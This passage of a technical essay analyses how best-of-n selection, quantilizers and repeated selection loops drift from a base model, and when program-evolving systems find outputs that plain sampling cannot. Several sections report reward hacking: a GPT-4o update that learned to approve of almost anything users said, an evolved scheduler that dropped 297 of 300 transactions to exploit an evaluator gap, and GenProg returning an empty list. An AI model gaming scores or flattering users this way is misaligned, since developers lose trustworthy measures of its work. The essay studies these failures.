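These figures assume that each individual output has negligible probability. The quantilizer has a higher win rate than best-of-n under the same limit on the density ratio, but a lower one at the same KL divergence. If q rises until the quantilizer's KL divergence is also 1.84 nats, its win rate falls to 92%.

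The protection is only as good as the base distribution. MIRI notes that quantilizers do badly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low utility, and in repeated games. Two choices that are each limited to a factor of 10 can together make a particular pair of actions 100 times as probable. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the design to a series of decisions, but it assumes that the harms from separate decisions are independent. If harms add up, the limit of 1/q carries over to the total. They did not add up in the parcel program, where storing old assignments did no harm until a later edit deleted the routine that handled new parcels.

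### When selection improves quality

The quality of the selected output depends on how wrong the proxy is and how often the base model writes something worth selecting. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* analyzes both together. It defines the proxy's error, ε, as the root-mean-square difference between proxy score and true quality over the base model's outputs. It then compares best-of-n with a comparator, which can be any better distribution of outputs that a developer would like to match. The shortfall is the comparator's average true quality minus that of best-of-n.

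The difficulty of matching the comparator depends on coverage, or how well the base model already represents the comparator's outputs. An output's density ratio is its probability under the comparator divided by its probability under the base model. The average coverage coefficient, C, is the mean of this ratio over the comparator's outputs, and the uniform coefficient, C∞, is the largest ratio for any output. Suppose a comparator behaves like the base model except that one output in a million is of a kind the base model writes once in a trillion. Then C is only about 2, but C∞ is a million.

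With quality on a scale from 0 to 1 and n large enough, the shortfall is at most a constant times

C × ln(1/ε)/n + ε√n.

The term C × ln(1/ε)/n shrinks as n grows, because more draws are more likely to include an output as good as the comparator's. The term ε√n grows, because more draws are more likely to include an output whose proxy score is far too high. The ε√n term follows from the limit on the density ratio. Selection weights each output's error by its density ratio, and by a standard inequality the average weighted error is at most ε times the square root of the average squared ratio, which can't exceed n.

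If ε is 0.01, this term is 0.04 at n = 16, 0.1 at n = 100 and 1 at n = 10,000, which is too large to rule out any loss. Losses can come close to the limit. Suppose the proxy overrates one output in 100 by 0.1 and scores the others correctly, which makes ε exactly 0.01. If the overrated outputs rank highest, best-of-100 returns one of them 63% of the time, for an average overestimate of 0.063.

The paper proves that best-of-n comes close to the best result any method could achieve if C∞ is small and n is about C∞ × ln(1/ε). This condition is strict because, according to the paper, C∞ should generally be much larger than C. If only C is small, best-of-n can fall short by around ε^(2/3) even with the best choice of n, while a better method could reduce the shortfall to around ε. For ε = 0.001, these shortfalls are 0.01 and 0.001, ignoring constants and logarithms.

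Choosing n well is also difficult in practice because the point at which more draws start to hurt can differ between prompts. The paper tested this on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with known answers, using the reward model OASST as the proxy. With several base models, accuracy rose and then fell as n grew, even though the selected answers had high proxy scores. The paper also proposes a more pessimistic selection algorithm whose guarantee doesn't weaken with more draws.

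### Judging by win rate

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, argue that this analysis underrates best-of-n because it measures the wrong things. The human choices that reward models learn from show which reply is better but not by how much. Best-of-n also uses only the order of the scores, so doubling every score changes the squared error but not which reply it selects.

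They therefore measure success by the win rate on true quality, which is the probability that the selected output is better than a fresh one from the base model, with ties counting half. They define the proxy's error as how often it ranks two base-model outputs differently than true quality does.

They also replace the coverage coefficients with the amount of the comparator's probability that exceeds M times the base model's probability. If the comparator writes some kind of program 5% of the time and the base model writes it 0.1% of the time, then at M = 16 the excess is 5 − 1.6 = 3.4 percentage points. A huge density ratio on a very rare output adds little to the excess. In the earlier example, where C∞ is a million, the excess is at most one in a million.

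With these measures, best-of-n with a well-chosen n is as good as any method that uses the same samples and scores, up to a logarithmic factor. The two analyses define success differently, so this doesn't contradict the 2025 result. But it weakens the case for abandoning best-of-n when a developer mainly wants replies that people prefer.

Reward hacking remains possible. Best-of-n can make an output at most n times as probable, so the part of the shortfall that comes from proxy error is at most about n times the disagreement rate, again ignoring constants and a logarithm. With 1% disagreement and n = 16, that limit is 16 percentage points of win rate. Reward models in use can be far less accurate; those in *CharacterFlywheel* are 55 to 60% accurate. Even if noisy labels explained three quarters of the disagreements, there would be no guarantee once n exceeded about 10. Best-of-n can still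 work well with such a proxy, because the limit is for the worst possible pattern of errors.

Win rate also doesn't measure how bad an output is. A parcel program loses a comparison whether it strands every van or is just a second slower than its rival. If one output in a thousand is ruinous, the win rate falls by at most a tenth of a percentage point. Sriraman and Block prove that a low disagreement rate doesn't ensure a small shortfall in average quality. Average quality or a direct limit on the failure rate is a better measure for someone worried about rare, serious failures, but the favourable result for best-of-n doesn't apply to either.

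To prevent reward hacking when the number of draws is large, Sriraman and Block propose drawing N outputs and returning a random one from the top N/M. This is a quantilizer with q = 1/M. The LessWrong forum page *Quantilization* calls quantilizers more of a theoretical tool than a practical design, but with language models this version requires only sampling and sorting. With M = 16, a developer could draw 10,000 programs and pick at random from the best 625, and no kind of error would become more than 16 times as common as it is in a single draw. Best-of-10,000 could make an error 10,000 times as common. The developer still has to choose M, and Sriraman and Block expect plain best-of-n to stay dominant where developers don't need to increase the number of draws freely.

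### The overoptimisation curves

The best-known example of quality rising and then falling under selection comes from an experiment by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, which Lambert describes in *Lecture 9* of a course on training language models with human feedback. A "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for human judges. The researchers used its labels on pairs of outputs to train smaller proxy models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then selected outputs using only a proxy and scored the results with both that proxy and the gold model.

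Under best-of-n, the proxy score kept rising while the gold score flattened and then fell. Reinforcement learning produced the same pattern but used about ten times as much KL divergence. With larger proxies, the gold score started falling later and fell less steeply.

OpenAI estimated at the time that, in tasks such as summarisation, reinforcement learning could typically reach a KL divergence of about 10 nats before true quality began to fall. Best-of-n would need an n of about 60,000 to reach the same divergence. But OpenAI found that at small KL divergences, best-of-n improved quality more per nat than reinforcement learning did, so a safe KL divergence for one method is a poor guide to what is safe for another.

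The curves are still standard teaching material, and Lambert presents the paper as seminal. The GSM8K experiment tested their general shape more directly, using known answers instead of a gold model, and found a similar rise and fall. The exact turning points are less reliable because they come from small reward models from several years ago. Lambert also points out that the gold model was itself a proxy, so real models diverge somewhat differently.

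Lambert sees the same pattern in a GPT-4o update that OpenAI released in April 2025 and withdrew three days later. The company's metrics looked good during training, but the model had learned to approve of almost anything users told it. If a proxy ranks the best outputs correctly, more draws don't make the result worse, so "always" is too strong in Lambert's summary that "optimizing a proxy hard enough always breaks it".

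### What a second generation breaks

The guarantees for best-of-n assume that the candidates are independent draws from the base model given only the task, that selection happens once, and that developers measured the proxy's error on outputs from the same distribution.

Independence between draws is the least important assumption. The density ratio is at most n because an output with probability p under the base model has at most an np chance of appearing among n draws. This holds even if the draws influence one another, provided that each draw taken alone follows the base model's distribution. The KL divergence is therefore still at most ln n. Only the tighter formula, ln n − (n − 1)/n, requires independent draws.

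Selecting more than once doesn't by itself break the guarantee. An engineer who runs best-of-16 sixteen times and keeps the best of the 16 winners has run best-of-256, so the density ratio is at most 256 and the KL divergence is at most 4.55 nats.

The guarantee no longer holds when the candidates come from a distribution other than the base model's, as in a second generation, where the model works from an earlier winner. In the invented parcel chain, three successive edits produced the lookup table six times in a thousand, whereas three draws from the base model could have produced it at most three times in a million.

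The proxy's measured error is then still a correct average for the base model, but it no longer describes the outputs being scored. An error too rare to affect that average may be common among the children of a particular winner.

Within the second generation, keeping the best of a parent's n children still makes any kind of child at most n times as common as it was among the model's revisions of that parent. To turn this into a limit on failures, a developer would need to know how often bad revisions of that parent score well on the proxy, but the parent didn't exist when people validated the proxy.

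## How selection compounds over generations

Best-of-n loses its guarantee in the second generation, but drift is still easy to calculate for one kind of loop. The loop draws 16 outputs, keeps the one with the highest proxy score, and retrains the model until its ordinary outputs have exactly the same distribution as those winners. It then repeats the process with the retrained model. No real training is this exact, but the calculation shows how much drift selection causes by itself, because the loop has no separate step for varying the winners.

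### Repeated best-of-n

After one round of retraining, each draw is equivalent to the best of 16 draws from the base model, so the best of 16 such draws is equivalent to the best of 256 from the base model. *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) gives the general rule that applying best-of-n G times produces the same distribution as applying best-of-n^G once. The rule holds because the best of n draws scores below a given level only if all n do. If a share u of the base model's outputs score below that level, a first-round winner does so with probability uⁿ. The best of n such winners does so with probability (uⁿ)ⁿ, and every further round multiplies the exponent by n again.

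Ten rounds of best-of-16 are therefore equivalent to a single round with about 1.1 trillion draws. The last column below continues the example of an error that occurs in one in a million base model outputs, assuming the proxy ranks outputs with that error above all others.

| Rounds of best-of-16 | Equivalent n in a single round | KL divergence from the base model, in nats | Sum of the per-round KL divergences | Rate of the error |
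|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 1.84 | 1.84 | 16 in a million |
| 2 | 256 | 4.55 | 3.67 | 256 in a million |
| 3 | 4,096 | 7.32 | 5.51 | 0.41% |
| 4 | 65,536 | 10.1 | 7.34 | 6.3% |
| 5 | 1,048,576 | 12.9 | 9.18 | 65% |
| 10 | 1.1 trillion | 26.7 | 18.4 | almost 100% |

The density ratio still cannot exceed 16^G, but by the fifth round that limit is above a million and no longer rules out anything for this error.

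If the error scores slightly below the top, above 99.99% of the base model's outputs, its rate rises to 16, 250 and then 2,720 in a million over the first three rounds. It falls to 93 in a million in the fourth round and practically zero after the fifth, because the loop replaces it with outputs that score even higher. Repeated selection therefore removes most of a proxy's errors but makes the ones at the very top of its ranking more common.

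The KL figures come from the single-round formula, which Beirami and colleagues showed is only an upper bound. For long programs, the formula stays accurate even at a trillion draws, but ties in the score can make its estimate far too high. If the score is the number of tests passed and one program in 10,000 passes them all, the KL divergence stops rising at 9.2 nats, because those programs all have the same score and further rounds don't favor any of them over the others.

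Sessa and colleagues built a training method on the rule. Training a model to imitate best-of-n directly requires choosing n in advance, and a large n takes a lot of compute because each winning example requires n draws. Their method instead trains the model to imitate best-of-2 or best-of-4 of an "anchor", an earlier copy of the model that they keep updating. *Faster WIND* (2024) describes the same approach, with the reference model updated as a moving average. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) notes that a single round of this training makes the model only as good as best-of-n of the model it started from, so further improvement requires more rounds.

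Sessa and colleagues compared fixed and moving anchors on a news-summarisation task. Models trained to imitate the best of 4, 8 or 16 samples from a fixed starting model soon stopped gaining reward, while those with a moving anchor kept gaining and moved steadily further from the starting model. With Gemma 7B, the KL divergence rose linearly during training. The formula also predicts linear growth, since each extra round of exact best-of-n adds about ln n nats.

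The drift doesn't seem to have done harm in these runs. Google DeepMind used the method for several released models, including Gemma 1.1, and Sessa and colleagues report gains on benchmarks and in side-by-side comparisons as well as in reward. They also list not having to choose a large n as an advantage. But n limits drift in a single round, and with this method n keeps growing as long as training continues.

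### Why KL budgets don't add

In the exact loop, ten rounds limited to 1.84 nats each reach a total KL divergence of 26.7 nats from the base model, more than their sum of 18.4. Each round's divergence is the average log density ratio over that round's own winners, but the total averages over the final winners, which are much more extreme. Nearly all of the final winners rank so high under the earlier models that each early round multiplies their probability by almost the full factor of 16, or 2.77 nats. Averaged over the final winners, the first eight rounds contribute 2.77 nats each, the ninth 2.71 and the tenth 1.84.

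Density ratios multiply from round to round, so their maximum logarithms add. At 2.77 nats per round, this gives an upper bound of 27.7 nats for ten rounds, only slightly above the true figure.

The gap is often much wider than in this example. Suppose the scores of a model's outputs follow a bell curve, and each round of training moves the whole curve up by one standard deviation without changing its width. The KL divergence between the curves before and after each round is 0.5 nats. This divergence grows with the square of the distance between the curves, so after ten rounds the curve is 50 nats from the original, ten times the sum of the divergences for the individual rounds. If each round had instead moved a different, unrelated trait by the same amount, the total would be only 5 nats. A loop that selects on the same proxy every round tends to push in the same direction each time.

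Limiting the KL divergence in each round gives little protection against a particular rare error. If a training method can move the model 0.1 nats from the previous round's model and uses all of that to make one kind of output more likely, it can raise that output's probability from one in a million to 1.2% in the first round and 66% by the fifth. The divergences of the five rounds add up to 0.5 nats, but the final model is 8.5 nats from the base model.

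### When the choice is probabilistic

Best-of-n always keeps the top-scoring output, while people choosing between outputs are less consistent. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) analyse loops with this less consistent selection in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*. Their example is Midjourney, which generates four images per request and lets users pick one to enlarge. JourneyDB, a dataset of synthetic images, contains the ones users picked. A model trained on such data learns from the preferred outputs of earlier models, whether or not its developers intended a selection loop.

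In their model, a person sees K candidates from the current model and picks each with a probability proportional to e^r, where r is the candidate's reward. The next model reproduces the distribution of the picks exactly. This gives the update

pₜ₊₁(x) = pₜ(x) · H(x),

where pₜ(x) is the probability of output x in round t. H(x) is K times the chance that the person picks x from a set containing x and K − 1 random outputs of the current model. That chance is below 1, so H is always below K. K therefore limits the density ratio in one round just as n does in best-of-n, and after t rounds the limit is K^t.

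As K grows, H(x) approaches e^r(x) divided by the average of e^r over the current model's outputs. Each round then multiplies every output's probability by e^r(x) and rescales, so t rounds multiply it by e^(t·r(x)) before rescaling. Ferbach and colleagues point out that this is the solution to KL-regularised training, which maximises the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the starting model. A large β keeps the model close to where it began. Running t rounds gives exactly the result of that training with β = 1/t, so each extra round has the same effect as weakening the penalty.

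The same algebra applies to the methods that Huang and colleagues analyse, where each stage is KL-regularised and the reference model is then reset to the latest version. If each stage finds the exact optimum for penalty β, five stages give the same result as one stage with penalty β/5. A β that is safe for one stage may therefore be unsafe when used for five.

Suppose there are two kinds of output, and the better kind has a reward higher by 1 but initially occurs once in a million outputs. With very large K, the odds of the better kind grow by a factor of e (about 2.7) each round, so it makes up more than half of the outputs after 14 rounds. With K = 2, this takes 36 rounds.

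Best-of-n drifts much faster because it ignores how much better one output is than another. Sessa and colleagues show that it also solves a KL-regularised problem, with the logarithm of an output's rank as the reward (apart from a small correction for repeated outputs) and β = 1/(n − 1). After five rounds, β is about one millionth for best-of-16 and one fifth for the looser selection. The rewards are on different scales, but β shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds under best-of-16 and only in inverse proportion to it under the looser selection.

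### Where pure selection ends up

Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average of e^r rises in every round by at least an amount proportional to the variance of e^r, so it keeps rising as long as the outputs differ in reward. If the first model gives the highest-reward outputs a positive total probability, the loop converges to the first model's distribution restricted to those outputs, and the probability of all other outputs goes to zero. If the first model produced one of the highest-reward outputs three times as often as another, the final model does too.

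They tested this with an image generator trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. In each round they generated 50,000 images, used simulated choices to select 2,500, and retrained the generator on those. When the reward was a classifier's probability that the picture showed an aeroplane, the output collapsed towards aeroplanes within ten rounds. A second experiment used the classifier's confidence in its most likely class as the reward. Although this reward did not specify a class, the class proportions became increasingly unequal because the classifier was more confident about some classes than others. Mixing real images into each round's training data kept the proportions roughly even.

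The second experiment is the closer parallel to a flawed proxy, because a side effect of the score that might seem minor in one round came to determine what the model produced. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, calculate how quickly such an advantage can build up. They use the same update on a reward scale from −1 to 1, with a separate parameter for how consistently people choose the higher reward. If that parameter is 1 and people choose among four candidates, a reward advantage of 0.1 cuts the odds of the lower-scoring output by at least 2.7% a round, which compounds to a factor of about 16 over 100 rounds.

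They also consider users whose preferences drift towards whatever the model shows them, which gives the loop many possible end points. An output eventually displaces all others if it starts with a large enough share and users already favour it strongly enough. Something similar might happen if developers kept retraining a reward model on labels from people who had got used to the loop's outputs.

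Raters also disagree with each other and with themselves. *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (Zhao, Fu and Pham, 2025) adds random noise to each rating to model this. If the noise has the same distribution for every output, the loop converges to the same result as it does without noise. If the distribution differs between outputs and K is very large, the loop maximises the average of e^(r + noise), which favours outputs with noisy ratings. With normally distributed noise of standard deviation s, an output gains the equivalent of s²/2 in reward. An output that divides raters, with s = 1, therefore beats one that raters agree on and whose average rating is 0.4 higher.

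Zhao and colleagues also prove that the end point is unstable, meaning that a tiny change in the rewards can move it far. If two kinds of output tie for the highest reward, both survive, but if an error in the score gives one of them an extra 0.001, the other eventually vanishes. With this looser selection, it vanishes slowly. Starting from equal shares, the favoured kind has only 52.5% after 100 rounds, even for very large K. Under best-of-16, the same error gives it more than 99.99% after one round. Loops that always keep the top scorer are therefore much more sensitive to small scoring errors than the theory of probabilistic choice suggests.

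### Finding a rare output and spreading it

In all of these results, pure selection multiplies an output's old probability by a finite factor, so an output that starts at zero stays at zero. This rules out very little, because a language model gives almost every string a nonzero probability, however small. In a real loop, the number of draws limits which outputs can be selected.

Five rounds of best-of-16 use 80 draws if each round selects a single winner. The chance that 80 draws from the base model include a given one-in-a-million output is about 0.008%, yet under the formula this output makes up 65% of the results. The figures differ because exact retraining gives the model the winners' whole distribution, including winners that no draw produced. A real model can learn only from the winners in its training data. To have a good chance of finding the output even once, the loop would need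 about a million draws in its first round, as many as plain sampling.

Once a sample contains the output, selection spreads it very quickly. Researchers have studied this in genetic algorithms, which evolve a population of candidate solutions. Goldberg and Deb's *A Comparative Analysis of Selection Schemes Used in Genetic Algorithms* uses difference equations to compare how fast different selection rules work. One rule, tournament selection, repeatedly picks a few members at random and keeps the best, as best-of-n does. Rudolph defines the takeover time as the expected number of rounds until copies of the best member fill the whole population, starting from a population that already contains one copy and with only selection acting. With tournaments of 16 in a population of 1,000, the best member's expected share rises from 0.1% to 1.6% after one round, about 23% after two, and about 98% after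 three.

Compounding helps a loop find something rare only if the intermediate steps also score higher. The invented parcel chain reached its lookup table through three edits, which a single revision had a 30%, 20% and 10% chance of making in turn. If the loop draws 16 revisions per round and the right edit always scores highest, the chance of finding that edit is 99.7% in the first round, 97% in the second and 81% in the third. The loop finds all three about 79% of the time, using 48 draws. Given only the task, the base model would write the finished lookup table once in a million tries.

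If the first edit had made the program slower, the loop would have discarded it, and the later edits would have had nothing to build on. A loop is good at finding flaws in the proxy that it can reach through a series of small gains, but it is no better than plain sampling at finding a flaw that raises the score only once several changes are all in place.

The parcel loop gets past the limits of pure selection because its variation step starts from the winner. Retraining can have the same effect if the model generalises. After training on programs that store distances in a table, a model might start storing other things as well, in combinations that no earlier version would have been likely to write. The theorems exclude this possibility by assuming that each new model only reproduces its winners. Without either a variation step that builds on winners or a retrained model that generalises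 from them, leaving the effective support would take an impractical amount of compute.

### A breeding model

A simple example shows how much variation can add. Each output has a single trait, x, and the proxy score rises with x. In the base model's outputs, x follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. In each generation, the model writes 16 revisions of the current parent. Each revision's x is the parent's x plus noise drawn from the same bell curve, and the highest-scoring revision becomes the next parent.

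The highest of 16 random values from a bell curve is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the loop gains that much per generation. Miller and Goldberg, in *Genetic Algorithms, Tournament Selection, and the Effects of Noise*, similarly used the statistics of ordered samples to predict selection pressure from tournament size.

If the first parent is at 0, the first generation is the same as best-of-16 from the base model, but later generations quickly diverge from it.

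| Method | Draws | Average x of the result |
|---|---|---|
| Best of 160 base-model outputs | 160 | 2.7σ |
| Ten rounds of best-of-16 with exact retraining | equivalent to 1.1 trillion | 7.1σ |
| Ten generations of 16 revisions | 160 | 17.7σ |

About four in a thousand base-model outputs exceed 2.7σ. The probability that one exceeds 17.7σ is about 10⁻⁶⁹, which is too low for any feasible amount of plain sampling to find one.

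The number of generations matters far more here than the number of draws in each. The same 160 draws split into 40 generations of four revisions would reach 41σ, because the best of four still gains 1.03σ each generation.

The breeding model is also a severe case in which the KL divergences from individual generations don't add up to the total divergence from the base model. In every generation, the winner is the best of 16 revisions of the current parent, so its distribution is only 1.84 nats from that of the parent's ordinary revisions. Over ten generations, these divergences sum to 18.4 nats, but the KL divergence between the tenth generation's winners and the base model's outputs is roughly 156 nats.

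Real loops are unlikely to keep improving at this rate, because the model assumes that improvements are as easy to find in the tenth generation as in the first. A program that is already fast, for example, usually has less room for further speedup. If the noise halved with each generation, the total gain would never exceed about 3.5σ.

### The pull back towards ordinary outputs

The breeding model also assumes that revisions keep everything that made their parent unusual. But a language model may rewrite part of a strange program into something more familiar. To include this, let x′ = ρx + noise, where x is the parent's trait, x′ is a revision's trait, and ρ is the share of the parent's advantage that its revisions keep on average. The breeding model is the case ρ = 1, while at ρ = 0 the parent's trait has no effect on its revisions and every generation is plain best-of-16.

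For any ρ below 1, the loop stalls at the point where the pull cancels the gain from selection, which is 1.77σ/(1 − ρ).

| ρ | After ten generations | Where the loop stalls | Base-model outputs beyond that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8σ | 1.8σ | 1 in 26 |
| 0.5 | 3.5σ | 3.5σ | about 1 in 5,000 |
| 0.8 | 7.9σ | 8.8σ | about 1 in 10¹⁸ |
| 0.9 | 11.5σ | 17.7σ | about 1 in 10⁶⁹ |
| 1 | 17.7σ | never | none |

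With ρ = 0.5, a developer could find equally extreme outputs by drawing a few thousand samples from the base model. The loop is then a more efficient way to sample, and premise 3 fails. With ρ = 0.8, premise 3 holds easily. The loop stalls at outputs rarer than one in a million once ρ exceeds about 0.63, and rarer than one in a billion once ρ exceeds about 0.71. A modest change in how closely revisions follow their parents therefore determines whether ordinary sampling could produce the same outputs.

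These thresholds are for 16 revisions per generation. With 256 revisions and ρ = 0.5, the loop would stall at about 5.6σ. Roughly one in a hundred million base-model outputs exceeds that level.

The breeding model and the exactly retrained loop are both illustrations, and neither predicts how far a particular system will drift. Real programs differ in many traits at once, their scores have ceilings, and most random edits to working code make it worse. But researchers could try to measure the breeding model's ρ. They could take some late winners, have the language model revise each one many times without selecting among the revisions, and plot the revisions' average trait against the parents' trait. The slope is an estimate of ρ. Breeders use the same kind of slope to estimate how much of a parent animal's advantage its offspring inherit.

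How a system revises programs probably affects ρ a great deal. A patch that changes ten lines of a 500-line program leaves the other 490 unchanged, which should keep ρ close to 1 for most traits. A prompt that shows the model an earlier program and asks for a complete rewrite gives the model more room to return to its usual patterns. The rephrasing chain from Geng and colleagues, for example, returned to its opening sentence after six rounds.

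A single loop can also have a high ρ for one trait and a low ρ for another. A model that revises the parcel program might restore its usual variable names within a round or two, but it is unlikely to add back a weight check that is missing from the code it is given.

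## What program-evolving loops have done

Ordinary runs give poor estimates of ρ, the share of a parent's advantage that its revisions keep, because selection and revision act at the same time. An experiment without selection shows more clearly what happens to a program when a language model revises it hundreds of times.

### Revision without selection

Gurkan and colleagues ran this experiment on short programs that steer an agent around a grid, written in a small language with instructions such as IF, WHILE and "turn left". At each step, a model received the current program and a request to change it, and any valid program it returned became the next parent, whether it was better or worse. Each chain lasted 300 changes. The main experiment used Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, one of Google's smaller models, and ran 150 chains, one for each combination of 50 wordings of the request and three starting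 programs.

Most chains soon repeated themselves. In 87% of them, over 93% of the changes led back to a structure (a program's skeleton, ignoring details such as turn directions) the chain had already visited. The median chain visited about 10 structures. Gurkan and colleagues also ran 150 chains with a classical mutation operator, which replaces a random part of the program with a randomly generated one. Those chains visited about 143 structures each, so the programming language allowed much more variety.

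The wording of the request made a large difference. The first four rows below are averages over 30 chains.

| Request to the model | Distinct programs | Distinct structures |
|---|---|---|
| "Generate a program that includes exploratory modifications." | 269 | 140 |
| "Create a program with minor but meaningful modifications." | 52 | 6 |
| "Produce a program that has been slightly restructured." | 44 | 16 |
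| "Generate a program with a small mutation applied." | 52 | 1.7 |
| Classical mutation, no model | about 270 | about 143 |

The choice of model also mattered. One chain with Claude Sonnet 4 visited only 6 programs, all with the same structure, while one with GPT-5 Mini in reasoning mode visited 301 programs with 225 different structures. These figures are less certain because Gurkan and colleagues ran only one chain for each pairing of model and request.

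A chain can have a low count because its revisions change very little or because they pull programs towards forms that the model favours. Since 300 changes produced 301 distinct programs, the count must include the starting program, so a chain with a single structure never changed the structure it began with. In the breeding model, its ρ is 1 but its noise is close to zero. Other chains moved before they settled. One passed through a series of programs and then alternated between two of them for most of its 300 steps, which looks more like the second explanation. Under selection, a loop whose revisions change very little moves slowly but keeps its gains, while a loop with a strong pull has to regain them in every generation.

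Selection could also make better use of rare new structures than these chains do. The median chain added about nine new structures in 300 changes, a rate of 3%. If a loop drew 16 revisions per generation at that rate, 39% of generations would contain at least one new structure, and the loop could build on any that scored well. The rate would probably be lower late in a run, because most chains found their new structures in the first 50 to 100 steps. Gurkan and colleagues leave open how selection interacts with the tendency to settle.

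Gurkan and colleagues survey work showing that other kinds of chain settle too. Perez and colleagues had models pass a text along, as in the game of telephone, and found that its toxicity, positivity and difficulty moved towards stable values. Wang and colleagues found that repeated paraphrasing often ends up alternating between two versions. Hintze and colleagues ran 700 loops that alternated between pictures and descriptions of them, and the results converged on 12 visual motifs. But Tacheny found that when a model repeatedly works on its own output, the prompt can determine whether the loop settles or keeps changing.

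These results count against the idea that repeated revision alone causes unlimited drift. But they don't test premise 3, because the chains had no task on which their outputs could be compared with fresh ones.

### Evolution against repeated sampling

A more direct test is to use a loop's budget for fresh attempts by the base model. In their October 2026 paper, Oved and colleagues made this comparison by replaying 600 logged runs of three program-evolving methods, OpenEvolve, EvoX and AdaEvolve, on five tasks. The three computer-systems tasks were scheduling requests to language-model servers (PRISM), sending data across a network cheaply (Cloudcast), and scheduling transactions. The two mathematical tasks were packing circles into a square and placing points in a triangle so that no three of them form a very small triangle (the Heilbronn problem). Each method had 40 independent runs of 200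 iterations on each task, all with gpt-5-mini.

Oved and colleagues compared evolved and fresh programs using equal numbers of tokens, and removed programs that exploited flaws in the scoring. Comparing equal numbers of attempts would have favoured evolution, because its prompts include the program to edit and some earlier programs. Each evolved candidate used 16,000 to 39,000 tokens, against 4,000 to 6,000 for a fresh one. With these adjustments, evolution led by 23 to 28% in the three Heilbronn pairings and by at most 5% in the others, one of which was a statistical tie.

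The comparison favours sampling in one respect, because it stops when the pool of 8,000 fresh programs runs out, at about a fifth of the tokens evolution used in the full runs. Evolution's scores were still rising at that point, while sampling's had nearly levelled off, so Oved and colleagues treat the margins as lower bounds.

A small lead in score can also mean a large difference in rarity. If doubling the number of samples barely improves the best one, closing even a 4% gap may take an enormous number of further samples. The last column below gives a rough estimate of that number, assuming each further doubling adds as much as the last one did.

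| Task | Evolution's lead at equal tokens | Gain from the last doubling of samples | Further doublings needed to catch up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heilbronn | 23 to 28% | 1.37% | 15 to 18 |
| Circle packing | 1 to 4% | 0.00% | no estimate possible |
| Transaction scheduling | 2 to 4% | 0.44% | 5 to 9 |
| Cloudcast | −1 to 5% | 3.63% | 1.4 at most |
| PRISM | under 0.5% | 0.38% | 1.3 at most |

The estimates are probably too low, since gains tend to shrink as the number of samples grows. For Heilbronn, sampling would need an estimated 300 million to 2 billion fresh programs to catch up. For circle packing, the last doubling of samples produced no measurable gain, although two of the three methods were 4% ahead of sampling. On both mathematical tasks, programs that score as well as the best evolved ones therefore seem to lie outside gpt-5-mini's effective support for any practical budget, as stated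 in premise 3. On PRISM and Cloudcast, sampling would probably have caught up with two or three times as many samples, so the loop had reached little that sampling couldn't reach with that budget.

Oved and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the task. On Heilbronn, a good program can be improved through a long series of edits, while on the other tasks a fresh attempt works almost as well. The breeding model assumes that edits keep producing improvements, as they do on Heilbronn.

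Evolution's lead also depends on the base model. With Claude Haiku 4.5, evolution led by 17 to 26% on Heilbronn and 1 to 7% on circle packing, much as before. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, however, it led by 53 to 59% on Cloudcast and 15 to 25% on transaction scheduling, so one model can reach a score that another falls far short of. All three are small models from 2025, and the gap may be quite different for the much stronger models of 2026.

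Longer runs helped only up to a point. *Evolution or Illusion?* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, September 2026) used the same tasks and methods to test whether a budget is better used on more runs or on longer ones. On the three systems tasks, the best score stopped improving after 60 to 171 of the 200 iterations in eight of the nine pairings. In the ninth, it stopped after 40 because a program that exploited a flaw in the evaluator had taken the lead. In the breeding model, a loop stalls like this when ρ is below 1, but a score also stops rising when a program is close to the best possible, and these figures don't show which was the cause. Programs can also keep changing after their score stops rising.

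The most widely known results of program-evolving loops come from AlphaEvolve. In *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) applied it to 67 mathematical problems. It rediscovered the best known solutions in most cases and improved on several. They also tested it with different numbers of parallel threads and different language models, but these tests don't show what plain sampling would have found.

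On several classical inequalities, AlphaEvolve proposed the correct answer immediately or within two iterations, so a handful of fresh samples would very likely have contained it too. Other problems took far longer. An earlier team had spent months looking for 112 points on a 64-by-64 grid with no three forming an isosceles triangle. AlphaEvolve found such a set after a few days, with advice in its prompt about what the best arrangements probably look like.

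A short hint can matter more than many iterations. When Georgiev and colleagues asked AlphaEvolve for small Nikodym sets, a type of set in finite geometry, it at first found only constructions well short of the best known. They reran the experiment and added that a construction of the better size was possible, without explaining how to build it. AlphaEvolve immediately found much better sets and eventually matched the known size. The base model's effective support depends on the prompt, so one extra sentence may expand it to include an output that would otherwise take many generations to reach. A comparison between evolution and sampling is therefore fair only if both get the same hints.

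### Flaws that the loops exploited

The best-documented case of a wrong score is the program that scheduled 3 of 300 transactions, which Oved and colleagues explain in *Evolution or Illusion?*. The evaluator calculates the score by dividing one million by the makespan (the time a schedule takes to finish) plus one. It checks for duplicate transactions but not for missing ones.

| Method | Transactions scheduled by its top program | Makespan | Score |
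|---|---|---|---|
| EvoX | 300 of 300 | 227 | 4,386 |
| OpenEvolve | about 255 of 300 | about 200 | 4,973 |
| AdaEvolve | 3 of 300 | 46 | 21,277 |

AdaEvolve's top program scheduled only one transaction from each of three 100-transaction workloads. Its score was over four times any earlier result, which made it easy to notice. Two of AdaEvolve's 40 runs found this trick. OpenEvolve's top program completed two workloads but left out about 45 transactions in the third. Its score was only 13% above that of the best complete schedule, so it could pass for a real improvement.

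Evaluators had this kind of gap long before language models wrote code. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2020) collects anecdotes from researchers who evolve programs and simulated creatures. In one, researchers gave GenProg, a system that repairs software by evolving patches, a faulty sorting program and tests that checked only whether the output was in order. GenProg changed the program to return an empty list, which counts as sorted. GenProg didn't use a language model, so a search can find such a gap even without a base model to drift from.

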